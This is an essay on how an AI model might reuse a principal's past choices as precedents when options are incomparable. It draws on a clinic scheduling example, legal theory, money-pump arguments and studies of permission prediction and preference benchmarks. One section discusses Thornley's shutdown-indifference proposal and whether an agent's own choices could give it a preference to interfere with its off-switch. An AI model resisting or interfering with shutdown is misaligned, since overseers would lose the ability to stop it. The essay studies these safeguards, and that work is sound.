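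On this view, the court creates the ranking in the reason model, so it is no objection that the ranking did not exist beforehand. The director could likewise adopt a rule that pain outweighs long-term illness, much as Nozick thought a decision could assign weights and set a precedent. Her rule would then bind the assistant because she adopted it.

But courts know when they are making precedents. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) describes how a judge who has decided a case gives reasons, which inform later decision-makers who use the case as a precedent. A director who answers a question about one patient may not intend to set a precedent. According to the Stanford entry, people don't normally treat a past decision as a reason to decide the same way again, unless someone has come to rely on it. They look back at an old decision mostly because they think it was right, and they reopen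 it if they come to doubt that. *Foolish Consistency*, a 1996 article by Christopher Peters, opens with Thomas Hobbes's remark that "No mans error becomes his own Law". Hobbes was writing about judges, but the remark fits the director even better.

### Why courts value consistency

Courts might instead have a reason to repeat a decision simply because the next case is similar. *Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?* (Marmor, 2004) examines whether they do, focusing on decisions that reasons don't fully determine. One of its examples has the same structure as the clinic example. A court must choose between an option that is better for economic efficiency and one that is better for environmental protection. The two are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better overall, and they are neither equal nor on a par. Should the court's choice bind the next court that faces the same options?

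Marmor finds that a court can be coherent without repeating its earlier choice, because coherence only requires applying reasons consistently. A court that chooses efficiency one year and the environment the next has not misapplied any reason if the reasons never settled the matter, and the change doesn't mean that either decision was wrong. The same goes for a director who chooses the earlier slot on Monday and the usual doctor on Friday, so an assistant has no grounds for reporting her Friday answer as an error.

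Marmor thinks equal treatment is a real but usually weak reason for consistency. Suppose any sentence between 8 and 12 years would be appropriate for an armed robbery, and one robber gets 10. If a second robber gets 12 for a case that is the same in every relevant respect, he may reasonably suspect prejudice. A practice of repeating the first sentence would reassure him and publicly affirm that the law treats people equally. But a prejudiced judge can always find some difference between two cases, so published reasons and the possibility of appeal may protect people better.

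Predictability matters more in some areas of law than in others. People should be able to work out their taxes in advance, but Marmor sees no comparable benefit in letting robbers calculate their exact sentences. Predictability also has drawbacks, because courts that vary their decisions can learn which ones work better and can serve people with different needs.

Some of this applies to the clinic, where a consistent practice would give patients less reason to suspect favouritism, but the drawbacks apply too. If the director wants to know whether seeing a familiar doctor improves her patients' health, an assistant that always repeats her first choice will leave her with no results from the alternative to compare. A written policy and someone to complain to might reassure patients at least as well as precedent does.

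Almost none of it applies to a traveller's holidays. A travelling companion might rely on the pattern of his past choices, but nobody else needs to predict where he will go, and he may well want a change. Marmor remarks that when reasons don't settle a choice in ordinary life, usually "we just make a decision and move on".

### Who may distinguish a case

English law lets lower courts distinguish the decisions of higher courts but not overrule them. If the director is the higher court and the assistant the lower one, it seems the assistant may distinguish her past resolutions. It should do so in one respect, by not applying a precedent when it notices a relevant difference, such as when a new patient is frightened of unfamiliar doctors and the earlier one was not.

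Judges can't refuse to decide, so a court that distinguishes a precedent must then decide the new case on its merits. The assistant can decline, so when it distinguishes a case, it should ask the director to decide. If it judged for itself whether the patient's fear outweighs his pain, it would be resolving a hard choice on her behalf with no answer of hers to go on. Only she may overrule a precedent, which constrains the assistant but not her. A court that overrules its own decision must at least regard it as wrong, but she can change her answer without thinking the earlier one was a mistake.

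A later court can also avoid a precedent in a less obvious way, which Mullins calls restrictive reinterpretation. It treats a fact of the old case as necessary to the result, even though the first court never relied on that fact. In the clinic, the assistant might decide that the first patient's trip abroad must have mattered, although the director mentioned only his pain. Mullins shows that if courts may do this without limit, the reason model becomes equivalent to the result model, and courts' stated reasons no longer bind anyone. He argues that the practice is closer to a limited kind of overruling than to distinguishing. If he is right, the assistant shouldn't do it without asking the director.

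Marmor also notes that "Judicial resourcefulness in distinguishing cases is almost unlimited". An assistant that treated every difference as relevant would go back to asking about every patient. If its designers rewarded it for asking less, it would have an incentive to overlook differences that the director would have cared about. The formal models don't settle which differences are relevant, because they start from a list of factors that someone has already drawn up. If the list contains only promptness and continuity, the model treats a frightened patient like any other. The director should therefore decide what goes on the list, or at least be able to see it.

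Even with a good list, several rules may fit the record equally well. Caputo argues that judges and AI systems share this problem, since both extend patterns in past decisions, or in training data, to situations that nobody foresaw. When precedents support more than one rule, a judge chooses by considering justice, policy or principle, and has the power to do so by virtue of the office. An assistant that did the same would be relying on values it acquired in training. Caputo notes that a model given only a vague principle fills in its meaning from its training data, in ways that are hard to detect before the model is in use.

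Caputo also describes a project, which he later joined, to align AI systems using cases. Researchers at the University of Washington collected legal questions and had experts evaluate possible AI responses. They also recorded which features of a case mattered to the experts, such as where the user lived or whether vulnerable people were involved. The researchers hope that people can agree about particular cases even when they disagree about principles. When he wrote, nobody had used the method to train a language model. Its precedents would differ from the director's because the experts knew they were judging examples for later use and supplied the relevant features along with their verdicts.

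## Remembering past choices only to avoid self-defeating sequences

An assistant can also use its record without inferring anything about what the director prefers. It can remember which slots a patient has already given up, so that a series of swaps doesn't leave him worse off than when he started. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) calls this a dynamic choice problem, in which a series of choices serves someone badly even though each one seemed to serve them well.

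### The single-souring money pump

Suppose a patient holds slot A, which scores 8 for promptness and 4 for continuity. On Monday slot B opens up, with scores of 4 and 8. The director doesn't rank A against B, and when the assistant asks, she agrees to move him. On Tuesday someone else wants slot B, and slot A is no longer available. The assistant could move the patient to slot A-minus, which is at the same hour as A but with a doctor who knows him less well, so it scores 8 and 3. B beats A-minus by 6.8 to 4.5 if promptness has a weight of 0.3, and A-minus beats B by 6.5 to 5.2 if the weight is 0.7. The director therefore has no preference here either and may agree again. If she does, the patient ends up with A-minus, which is worse than A at every weight.

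Neither swap was a mistake by itself, and asking the director didn't help, because each question covered only two slots. If she tosses a coin both times, the patient ends up with A-minus one time in four.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls this structure the single-souring money pump, because one option returns in a slightly worse, or "soured", form. A money pump is a series of trades that leaves someone paying for what she could have kept for free. In the best-known kind, the victim prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so she wants every trade. When the options are incomparable, she is free to refuse, so Gustafsson calls the pump "non-forcing". A swindler couldn't rely on it, because she might stop at B, but a few cancellations could lead a clinic through the same sequence.

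An assistant that remembers the patient gave up A can refuse the second swap without asking. It relies only on the director's actual preference for A over A-minus and never ranks A against B, so it doesn't matter whether her answer on Monday came from a preference or a coin toss. The same kind of memory would stop Hájek and Rabinowicz's longer chain of swaps at its last step, which leads to an option worse than the first.

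An assistant that treated Monday's answer as a preference would refuse the swap too. It would infer from the choice of B over A that the director's weight is below 0.5, and A-minus is better than B only if that weight is above about 0.56. But it would also apply the 0.5 limit to the next patient.

### Whether a lost option should still count

Gustafsson thinks a rational person would ignore slot A on Tuesday. He defends a principle called Decision-Tree Separability, which says that whether an option is rational depends only on what the person can still reach when she chooses. Slot A is out of reach by then, so he considers it a sunk cost. He places the mistake in Monday's swap, when she turned down something better than what she ended up with. On his view, someone who can't rule out taking A-minus later should therefore keep A. This is a step in his argument that rational preferences must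 be complete.

The assistant's memory doesn't lead it into the usual sunk-cost mistake of accepting something worse now because of what has already been spent. The director doesn't prefer A-minus to B, so by her own standards she loses nothing when the assistant keeps B. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that work by Petersen and by the philosopher Elliott Thornley strongly challenges the separability principle.

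Another way to avoid the pump is to keep what one has unless something better is offered. The patient would then keep slot A on Monday, and the assistant would need no record of earlier slots. Mu (2021), in *Sequential Choice with Incomplete Preferences*, studies a chooser who follows this rule while working through a list of options. *Choices without preferences* (2025) argues that such conservative policies can effectively implement incomplete preferences, and that this may explain some habits psychologists have treated as anomalies, including people's attachment to what they already own.

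Keeping the current slot has two drawbacks for the clinic. The patient ends up with whichever slot they happened to get first. The assistant can also miss an improvement. Suppose that on Tuesday a patient holding B could exchange it for a better version of A, with continuity raised to 5. A patient who refused B on Monday could not make that exchange.

### Dynamic Strong Maximality

In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, Bradley (2015) proposes a rule, Strong Maximality, for choosing from a single menu. A person first eliminates every option to which she strictly prefers another. She then eliminates any remaining option that she regards as exactly as good as one already eliminated, and repeats this step until she can eliminate no more. She may choose any option that is left. Given A, A-minus and B together, the director would eliminate A-minus and could choose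 either A or B.

The second step matters only for people whose preferences aren't transitive. Bradley requires only Suzumura consistency, which is weaker than transitivity. Under this condition, if a chain of options, each at least as good as the next, leads back to its starting point, no option in the chain may be strictly preferred to the next. He shows that the rule always leaves a person something to choose if and only if her preferences meet this condition. The director's preferences come from a range of weights, so they are transitive and therefore meet it.

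Strong Maximality doesn't stop the money pump if she applies it to one menu at a time, because on Tuesday the menu contains only B and A-minus. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) extends it to sequences with Dynamic Strong Maximality, under which the agent considers whole plans instead of single options. Among the available plans that are acceptable when it chooses, the agent may pick any that "wasn't previously strictly dominated by any other such plan". A plan strictly dominates another if the agent strictly prefers it.

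On Monday there are three plans: keep A, move to B and stay there, or move to B and then to A-minus. By Tuesday the patient has B, and both remaining plans are acceptable on their outcomes alone. But on Monday, keeping A dominated the plan that ends in A-minus, so the assistant rules that plan out and the patient keeps B. Because the rule uses past options only to choose among plans that are acceptable now, it never requires the agent to act against a current preference.

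The table compares this rule with the alternatives for a patient who starts with A. The results for Petersen's rule apply to an assistant that knows about both offers in advance.

| How the assistant decides | B on offer, then A-minus in exchange for B | B on offer, then the improved A in exchange for B | Another patient, same choice of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settles each swap separately | A, B or A-minus | A, B or improved A | Open |
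| Keeps the current slot unless the new one is better | A | A | Whichever the patient has |
| Dynamic Strong Maximality | A or B | B or improved A | Open |
| Treats each answer as a preference | A or B | A, B or improved A | Repeats the last answer |

### What the theorems guarantee

Petersen calls an agent "invulnerable" if its preferences can't force it to accept a sure loss and it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when it has a choice. The theorems show that following Dynamic Strong Maximality is enough to make an agent invulnerable, although how much uncertainty the rule can handle depends on how the agent plans.

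One kind of agent looks ahead at every choice and picks an acceptable plan, which it may later replace with another. If there are no chance events, this agent can reach exactly the outcomes that Strong Maximality would allow if the agent chose once among all the outcomes. This also holds with chance events, as long as their probabilities don't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

Another kind of agent predicts its own later choices and reasons backwards from them. Petersen proves the guarantee for this agent without that restriction, whereas ordinary Strong Maximality can fail to provide it. Agents that choose a plan at the start and always stick to it avoid dominated plans by construction.

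The theorems assume that the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent and don't change, that its beliefs are precise probabilities, that the sequence is finite, and that the agent knows which choices and chance events may lie ahead. The assumption of fixed preferences is the most likely to fail in a clinic. If the director learns on Tuesday that the less familiar doctor is a specialist in the patient's illness, she may come to prefer A-minus to A. The assistant would then refuse a good swap because of an outdated comparison, so it should drop an option from its list when the ranking that put it there changes.

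Petersen's later journal article, *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom*, looks for the most permissive rule of this general kind for agents whose preferences are incomplete but transitive. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists the article as forthcoming.

### Trammelling

A rule that excludes options because of past choices might exclude more and more options, until the agent acts as if it ranked everything. Petersen calls this trammelling. It resembles the collapse of the director's weight range, but it can happen even if nobody misreads an answer.

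The worry comes from research on AI systems that people can switch off. Thornley has proposed building agents that have no preference between outcomes in which they shut down at different times, so that they have no reason to interfere with their off-switch. The proposal would fail if an agent's own choices gradually gave it such a preference.

In a part of the paper written with Eric Chen, Petersen argues that trammelling doesn't occur when the agent knows what choices and chance events may lie ahead. They imagine a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but the mule was free to walk to the water and still has no preference. Petersen and Chen care about which plans were permissible at the start. They offer a conceptual argument, not a theorem, and acknowledge that sceptical readers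 may not accept it.

Petersen also gives formal results for an agent that discovers choices it hadn't imagined, in cases without chance events. If a new choice only rearranges outcomes the agent already knew about, the agent chooses among the acceptable ones as arbitrarily as before.

Trammelling can occur if new outcomes appear. Suppose the assistant moves a patient from A to B without foreseeing that A-minus might come up. When it does, the assistant has to keep B, although the director doesn't rank B against A-minus. But if all the available options are incomparable and no option anywhere in the sequence is better than any of them, the assistant can still choose any of them.

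Petersen also puts a limit on trammelling. If the outcomes fall into groups, and the agent can compare any two outcomes within a group but none from different groups, then its choice stays arbitrary among at least as many outcomes as there are groups, however many choices it makes. For example, if apples and wines form two groups, the agent may always choose either the best apple or the best wine.

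This limit doesn't apply to the clinic, because the slots don't divide into such groups. A version of slot A with continuity 7 is better than both the original A and B, so it would have to be in the same group as both, even though A and B are incomparable. The same problem arises for most sets of options that a range of weights leaves partly unranked, as long as some options beat both members of an incomparable pair.

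### Whether the rule only completes the ranking sooner

In the comments on Petersen's paper, John Wentworth objects that the proposal "frontloads all the trammelling", because the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. This is true even if we don't know beforehand which plan it will pick. For an agent with an off-switch, Wentworth cares about what it actually does, not what it might permissibly have done.

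Petersen replies that one choice doesn't reveal a ranking. An agent that picks B from a menu of A, B and an improved A might take the improved A next time, even if B had become slightly better. A complete ranking can therefore fit the agent's first choice and still predict later ones wrongly.

Wentworth then restates the designer's question as whether the agent would spend anything to bring about one of two outcomes it is supposed not to rank. Petersen saw the trammelling results as grounds for optimism but hadn't yet worked out how the rule would behave alongside the rest of Thornley's proposal.

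They seem to be answering different questions. Petersen's reply explains why an observer shouldn't infer a general preference from the plan an agent follows, but it doesn't show that an agent partway through a long plan behaves differently from one that has such a preference. An assistant that finishes one patient's booking and then treats the next patient's choice as open avoids much of the difficulty, because its plans are short and later choices have no bearing on earlier ones.

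### Why an agent might gain by completing its preferences

Petersen was responding to an earlier argument by Wentworth and David Lorell that incomplete preferences lead agents to do worse than they could. In *Why Not Subagents?*, they describe someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. No single utility function fits these attitudes, because anchovy would need the same score as both mushroom and pepperoni, which would make those two equal. Wentworth and Lorell call this pattern "strong incompleteness", and it is what the small-improvement test detects.

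Such an agent is like a committee whose members each have a complete ranking and change the current option only if they all agree. A committee that has mushroom pizza would refuse to exchange it for anchovy, even if it could then exchange the anchovy for pepperoni. The members could do better with a contract in which each gives way in some situations. Wentworth and Lorell argue that once such a contract leaves no further gains, the agent will, with probability 1, have lost its strong incompleteness. They don't establish which preferences it will end up with.

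The clinic can lose out in the same way. Suppose one patient is booked with his usual doctor and could move to an earlier slot with another doctor, gaining 6 points of promptness and losing 4 of continuity. Another patient has an early slot and could move to her usual doctor, gaining 5 points of continuity and losing 3 of promptness. The director has no preference about either change, so an assistant that keeps existing bookings makes neither. But together the changes would add 3 points of promptness and 1 of continuity, which is an improvement however the two are weighted.

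Petersen's main reply is that Wentworth and Lorell assume an agent that looks only one step ahead and keeps its current option unless it prefers the new one. An agent that considers whole plans and follows Dynamic Strong Maximality would end up with either pepperoni or anchovy, without needing to rank them. Petersen also questions whether results about a bargaining committee apply to a single agent with gaps in its preferences. Wentworth thinks a single agent would bind itself in the same way but says he hasn't worked through the math.

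Another commenter finds it suspicious that the agent avoids losses so well, and suggests that it can't do better because it already acts as the committee would after making its deal. Petersen answers that two committee members who had bargained would divide the outcomes between them, whereas an agent following the rule might always take one outcome, always take the other, or switch between the two.

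The five patients from the earlier table give some support to each side of the argument. Suppose the assistant knows all five cases on Monday morning and the director judges a week by its total scores. For 22 of the 32 possible weeks, some other week has a higher total at every weight from 0.3 to 0.7. Avoiding those 22 leaves ten, including the six that fit a single weight. So the director has a real choice even without a complete ranking, but most of her sensible options are weeks that someone with a definite weight would choose.

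Those gains depend on adding one patient's scores to another's. A director might reasonably refuse to do this, since a shorter wait for one patient doesn't compensate another for losing their doctor. If she refuses, the argument gives the assistant no reason to complete her preferences. Even if she allows the addition, the argument supports choosing a consistent set of bookings but not any particular weight. An assistant that chose the weight itself would be acting on a preference she doesn't have.

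### One patient's swaps and the next patient's booking

An assistant can make modest practical use of this memory. It can keep a list of the slots each patient has given up and, before proposing a swap, check whether the new slot is worse than one of those at every weight. It can delete the list after the appointment. If B falls through and only A-minus remains, the assistant should still book A-minus, since nothing better is available.

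The list saves a question only when the director would otherwise have to consider an option worse than one the same patient has already turned down. In the example, she answers one question on Monday and none on Tuesday. If A came free again on Tuesday, the assistant would have to ask her whether to move the patient back, because neither A nor B is worse than the other.

With precedent, an assistant can ask her fewer questions because it applies her answer about one patient to another. Remembering what each patient gave up does not reduce the number of questions when the patients' cases are unconnected. In the first week of the earlier example, an assistant with only this memory would ask her about all five patients.

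## What happened when systems generalised from earlier decisions

Smartphones have used people's answers as precedents for about a decade. From version 6.0, Android followed a rule called "ask on first use": it asked for permission the first time an app wanted a type of data, such as the phone's location, and then applied that answer to every later request by the same app for the same data. Asking every time would have been impractical. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, recorded a sensitive request about every six seconds on each phone they studied.

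### Ask on first use

The researchers followed 131 people, who used specially modified phones for about a month on average. Once a day, the phone showed the participant one request that an app had just made and asked whether they would have allowed it. The answer had no effect on the app. Participants would have refused 60% of the 4,224 requests they judged. The researchers then checked how often a person's first answer about an app and a type of data matched their later answers.

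The table gives the median agreement with participants' wishes. "Steady" participants refused either fewer than 10% or more than 90% of requests, and all the others were "varying".

| Method | Steady (53%) | Varying (47%) | Everyone | Questions per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything after installation | 6% | 44% | 25% | 0 |
| Ask on first use | 93% | 64% | 85% | 12 |
| Model of context | 99% | 75% | 92% | 24 |

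Ask on first use worked well for participants who gave nearly the same answer whatever the circumstances. For participants whose answers depended on circumstances, such as whether the app was open on the screen, the first answer was wrong more than a third of the time.

Narrower precedents did not improve agreement for participants whose decisions varied. Asking separately about visible apps and background apps raised the number of questions from 12 to 16, but agreement for these participants stayed at 64%. Their decisions also depended on something the phone did not treat as relevant.

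The model of context used the type of data, the time of day, whether the app was visible and how often the person had refused similar requests. It needed twice as many answers as ask on first use. Wijesekera and colleagues reduced that number by training the model on other people's answers and then asking each new person only first-use questions. After 12 questions, it agreed with participants 96.8% of the time. For participants whose decisions varied, it made 43% fewer errors than ask on first use.

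All of this concerns ordinary preferences about privacy. Participants could answer only yes or no, so any who had no view had to pick one, as ten of them may have done. The model had low confidence in some of its predictions for these ten, and its median accuracy for them was only 60%. The researchers suggest that such participants either answered at random or responded to something the model did not measure, but the researchers had no data to tell which.

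They propose that a phone should ask such people fewer questions and accept more mistakes, since further questions would annoy them without improving the predictions. That may be sensible for phones, but in the clinic, a director whose answers looked random might be noticing things about her patients that the assistant had not recorded. In that case, it would be a mistake to ask her fewer questions.

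### Letting an AI agent share data

An AI agent that books a flight may need its user's passport number, calendar and card details. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a system could predict which data people would let an agent share. They gave 205 people imaginary tasks and four possible answers: always share, share but ask me next time, don't share but ask me next time, and never share.

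Participants could therefore decide whether each answer should become a precedent. They chose "always" 34% of the time and "never" 11% of the time, so for more than half of their answers they wanted to be asked again. They wanted this for about 42% of answers about entertainment and 61% of those about finance. People also gave fewer standing permissions when the agent made mistakes. When it requested data that the task did not need, the proportion of participants who never chose "always" rose from 17% to 26%.

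To predict answers, the system gave a language model a person's past decisions and some facts about them, along with predictions based on people who had answered similarly. Its accuracy depended heavily on the person's record:

| Past tasks on record | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.9% |
| 1 to 4 | 77.7% |
| 4 to 16 | 85.1% |

Participants had agreed to share in 69% of the test decisions, so always predicting "share" would have been more accurate than the system with no record of past decisions. The first few precedents provided most of the system's information about a particular person.

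When Wu and colleagues counted only the system's high-confidence predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but those predictions covered 25.9% of requests. An agent that acted only on them would have to ask about the other 74%.

The researchers based these figures only on "always" and "never" answers. They left out every answer that included "ask me next time", as well as participants who had given standing answers for fewer than five tasks. The 85% therefore describes ordinary preferences that people were willing to see extended. Someone who answers "yes, but ask me next time" may have no settled preference, may expect the details to matter, or may want to monitor the agent. The tests don't show whether the system would have identified those decisions as ones to leave to the person.

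For one participant, accuracy was only 49%. This person usually shared data about travel, health and the home but refused to share data about finances, shopping and social life. The researchers suspect that the system applied the pattern from one group of topics to the other.

### Agents that remember and stop asking

Newer work gives agents a written memory of what the user wants and tests whether they ask at the right times. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026), agents did object-handling and online shopping tasks. Those that could ask before acting did much better on their first attempts than those that learned only from corrections. But asking first was not enough once the users' preferences changed. An agent that had written confident notes no longer detected ambiguity, so it stopped asking and missed that its notes were out of date.

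The clinic's assistant has the same weakness, because it never asks about cases that its record seems to settle. The agents in the experiment were working from notes that had once been correct, but the assistant's note would have been wrong from the start if the director had picked arbitrarily.

*iPrefBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that operate a phone, separates questions that the user's history can answer from those only the user can answer. With more history, agents asked fewer questions, and a larger share of those were necessary. But they were hardly any better at handling matters that only the user could settle. When a separate step prompted agents to look for gaps before acting, they asked more of the necessary questions but also more unnecessary ones.

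A longer record helped agents use the information in it, but hardly helped them with information that was missing from it. Here too, the missing information was an ordinary preference that the user could state when asked. Incomparable options would probably be harder to spot than a missing preference, because the director's earlier choices make it look as if the history contains an answer.

Earlier methods scored a question by how much its answer would improve the current decision. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) instead proposes scoring a preference by how much it helps with later tasks. This makes sense if the user has preferences to discover. But the clinic's director may have no preference near the middle of her weight range, where questions settle the most later cases. If she has none, an arbitrary answer would settle the largest number of bookings.

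### Remembered preferences in the wrong place

An agent can also remember a preference correctly but apply it where it doesn't belong. *OP-Bench* (2026) tested chatbots with several kinds of memory for this fault, which includes bringing up irrelevant facts about the user and agreeing with the user too readily. Scores were 26% to 61% lower with memory than without. For example, the small model GPT-4o-mini scored 83 without memory, 56 with a simple system that looks up stored passages, and 40 with one that also summarises them.

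Comparing these systems with a chatbot that has no memory is somewhat unfair, since it can't misuse facts it doesn't have. Comparing memory systems with each other is more useful to a designer. More elaborate systems, which condense conversations into a profile of the user, tended to do worse, possibly because a summary leaves out the circumstances. "Prefers early appointments" is easier to misapply than a record that the director gave an early slot to a patient in pain.

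Instructions do not seem to stop models from applying preferences too widely. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would hold back a user's stored preferences when writing to other people in situations where social or institutional norms made them inappropriate. The models that followed preferences most faithfully also misapplied them most often. Neither better reasoning nor prompts telling models to be selective fully solved this. The researchers conclude that current models treat preferences as "globally enforceable rules".

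The most recent of these tests, *PairPref* (2026), used 1,227 pairs of situations to check whether a model can tell when a preference the user still holds should affect the answer. Models often selected the appropriate reply when given a choice, but when they wrote their own, they often applied the preference in both situations of a pair. A designer who tested an assistant only by asking whether a precedent applied could therefore miss cases where the assistant misapplies it when making bookings.

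The users in these tests had real preferences by design, so the results are not direct evidence about incomparable options. They do suggest that systems tend to apply even a sound precedent too broadly.

### Following a value or a surface feature

A precedent can also fail because the system infers the wrong reason for the earlier choice. Suppose a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments, even when she has to wait longer, and all of these doctors happen to practise family medicine. An assistant could conclude that she wants clear explanations or that she wants family doctors. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a test of which conclusion language models draw.

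Each trial showed a model 5, 20 or 40 choices by a fictional user, who always picked the option that combined the same value with the same surface feature. For example, the user might always choose an AI tool that avoided harm and wrote formally over one that promoted justice and wrote informally. The model then had to predict a choice with the pairings swapped, between a tool that avoided harm but wrote informally and one that promoted justice but wrote formally. Its prediction showed whether it had followed the value or the surface feature.

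The researchers used 11 values, mostly from moral philosophy and cross-cultural psychology, and 20 pairs of surface features that people had rated as shallow. They set the choices in eight fields, including healthcare and finance. Nine models from Google, OpenAI and Meta gave about 105,000 usable answers.

The models followed the value in only 30% of cases, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The best model followed it 40% of the time and the worst 23%. Longer records made no difference, with rates of 31% for 5 examples and 30% for both 20 and 40. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones from the same family in three of five comparisons. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models reason step by step, the rate fell to 25%, apparently because the models often wrote about surface features. Instructing them to follow the underlying value raised the rate only to 33%.

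The clinic could easily produce the same kind of record. Suppose the director has chosen the earlier slot ten times, and each time it was in the morning. The next patient can have an afternoon slot this week or a morning slot next week. If the director chose the earlier slots because they were sooner, the assistant should book this week's slot. A model that behaved as in the benchmark would book next week's slot about seven times out of ten, and ten more decisions in which the earlier slot was also in the morning would not correct it.

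The 30% is not a simple error rate, however, because the value and the surface feature were perfectly correlated in the examples, so the record alone did not show which one mattered to the user. Under the a fortiori rule, the precedents do not settle the case, because the new option lacks one of the features that the winning options had. An assistant could ask the user, but the benchmark accepted only "Option A" or "Option B", so it shows which way models lean when they have to guess.

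People might not do much better on the same evidence. In a check on the materials, participants predicted the user's choice correctly 91% of the time, but the researchers had told them which value the user preferred. Models were also highly accurate in similar checks that named the values, so they seem to struggle with working out the value from the choices. A short reason from the director, such as "he shouldn't have to wait", would tell the model the value, as long as it was why she made the choice and not an explanation she came up with afterwards.

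The models tested, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The benchmark also concerns ordinary preferences. The values in it often conflict in ways that could make options incomparable for a real person, but each fictional user consistently ranked one value above the other.

### When principles conflict

Companies train language models on human judgments of which of two responses is better, and the people judging often have to choose between conflicting principles. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues examined two public collections of such judgments in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025). For each pair of responses, they had GPT-4o decide which one, if either, each of 21 chatbot principles favoured. In 15% to 20% of the pairs, at least two principles favoured different responses.

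They then measured how often each principle prevailed when it conflicted with another. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness favour different responses in 100 pairs, and an annotator chooses the harmless response in 70. Harmlessness then has a "supremacy" of 0.7 over helpfulness. The researchers used these shares to calculate a priority for every principle, much as chess ratings are calculated from match results, and compared the order of priorities across people and models.

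Reward models trained on the human judgments could closely reproduce people's priorities. Language models trained with those reward models did not reliably acquire the same priorities, and those of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed considerably from people's. An assistant built on such a model could therefore have the director's past answers on record and still rank priorities differently from her when it settles a new conflict.

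The annotators' judgments were not always sound precedents. When no principles conflicted and at least one favoured a response, people chose the other response 29% of the time in one collection and 14% in the other. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrary discretion, while *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) would describe many of these judgments as misreading or ignoring the principles. The annotators may also have cared about something missing from the list. GPT-4o went against the principles in at most 1% of such cases, but this is weak evidence of good judgment because GPT-4o had also decided what each principle favoured.

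The study cannot identify incomparable options, though one would expect to find them where principles conflict. It classes annotators who prefer neither response as "indifferent", whether they consider the responses equal or incomparable, and excludes these cases when it calculates priorities. A supremacy of 0.5 could come from annotators with firm but opposite views or from annotators with no view.

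### People whose own answers change

The stability of a person's answers limits how accurately any system can predict them. If someone decides by tossing a coin, for example, no system can expect to be right more than half the time. Participants in the kidney experiment by Boerstler and colleagues sometimes departed from their usual answers on controversial pairs. To do better than always predicting the usual answer, a system would have to foresee when they would do so.

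To look beyond the repeated questions, the researchers also trained a separate statistical model on each of a participant's sessions and used it to predict the participant's choice for all 5.76 million possible pairs of patients. In the larger study, models from two sessions with the same person made the same prediction for 79.6% of pairs on average, compared with 73.4% for models of two different people.

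Some of the disagreement arises because one session provides little data. To estimate how much, the researchers trained models on the answers of simulated participants who always applied a fixed rule, and those models agreed on 88.6% of pairs. About nine percentage points of the disagreement within a person therefore seem to come from the person rather than from the limited data. The comparison between people probably makes disagreement within a person look slightly closer to disagreement between people than it is, because each person's overall model drew on all of their sessions and was less affected by chance.

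Few of the changes look like slips. Participants in the larger study had to confirm each choice of which patient would get the kidney, and they went back less than 2% of the time, even on controversial pairs.

People's answers are least stable in close cases, where an assistant most needs them to be reliable because these cases reveal the most about how someone weighs competing considerations. An assistant that asks only when a case falls inside the director's weight range is collecting precedents from close cases. More of her answers from the same day would not help much if she weighed things differently the next day.

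Boerstler and colleagues note that some participants may have been indifferent on close calls, in which case they could have changed their answers without changing their views. The researchers did not test for this, or for whether participants found the options incomparable. They also point out that the patients would not be indifferent, and neither would the clinic's patients. The participants had nothing at stake, and doctors who make such decisions for a living might answer more consistently.

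### Testing a precedent that began as a pick

None of these experiments had people mark options as incomparable, applied their resolutions to new cases, and then asked them what they thought of the results. Wu and colleagues' permission study came closest, because participants could ask to keep a decision for themselves, but the researchers set those answers aside.

Most of these studies report accuracy, which would be a poor measure in such an experiment. If the director has no preference between two slots, the assistant's booking may differ from her next answer without being a mistake.

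An experiment could instead use the way small things influence picks. Researchers could randomly vary which slot appears at the top of the screen, so that more of one group begins by choosing early slots and more of the other begins with the usual doctor. The assistant would extend each person's first answers over some weeks of bookings. The researchers would then show participants the resulting pattern, tell them how it began, and ask whether they accept it as their own policy. If each group mostly accepted the pattern it had been steered towards, their acceptance would be poor evidence that the assistant had found a preference they already held. If many participants rejected the pattern, an assistant would need the principal's approval before relying on precedents that began as picks.

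## When an assistant may act on a past resolution without asking

Asking for the principal's approval uses up some of the time that precedents save, so an assistant should ask only if it has to. The argument that it has to ask rests on three premises:

1. Resolving a choice between incomparable options does not by itself express a preference.
2. An assistant that settles later cases by that resolution acts as if the principal had a preference.
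3. Acting for someone on a preference that she neither holds nor endorses wrongs her or misrepresents her.

If all three premises are true, the clinic's assistant shouldn't book a slot based on an earlier answer unless the director has agreed to that use of it. Each premise is open to a serious objection.

### Whether one option was better all along

Epistemicists would dispute the claim that a resolution expresses no preference. They think a choice is hard because the person doesn't know, and can't find out, how the options compare. Schulz (2023) defends this view in *Parity versus Ignorance* and says that philosophers often mention it but rarely defend it. Wang cites another defence, by Paul Forrester, but rejects the view, as does Chang in *Hard Choices*. If the epistemicists are right, the director's "A" may be a sign that A was the better slot, and the assistant would have a reason to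 repeat it.

The director's choice would be a weak sign of which slot is better. Suppose A and B are equally likely to be better, and she picks the better one 60% of the time without knowing how. If she picks A, the probability that A is better rises from 50% to 60%, so an assistant that treated the matter as settled would be wrong four times in ten. To be 90% sure of A, the assistant would need at least six more "A" answers than "B" answers, all independent of one another. If her ignorance is irresolvable, she may do no better than chance, and then no number of answers would help.

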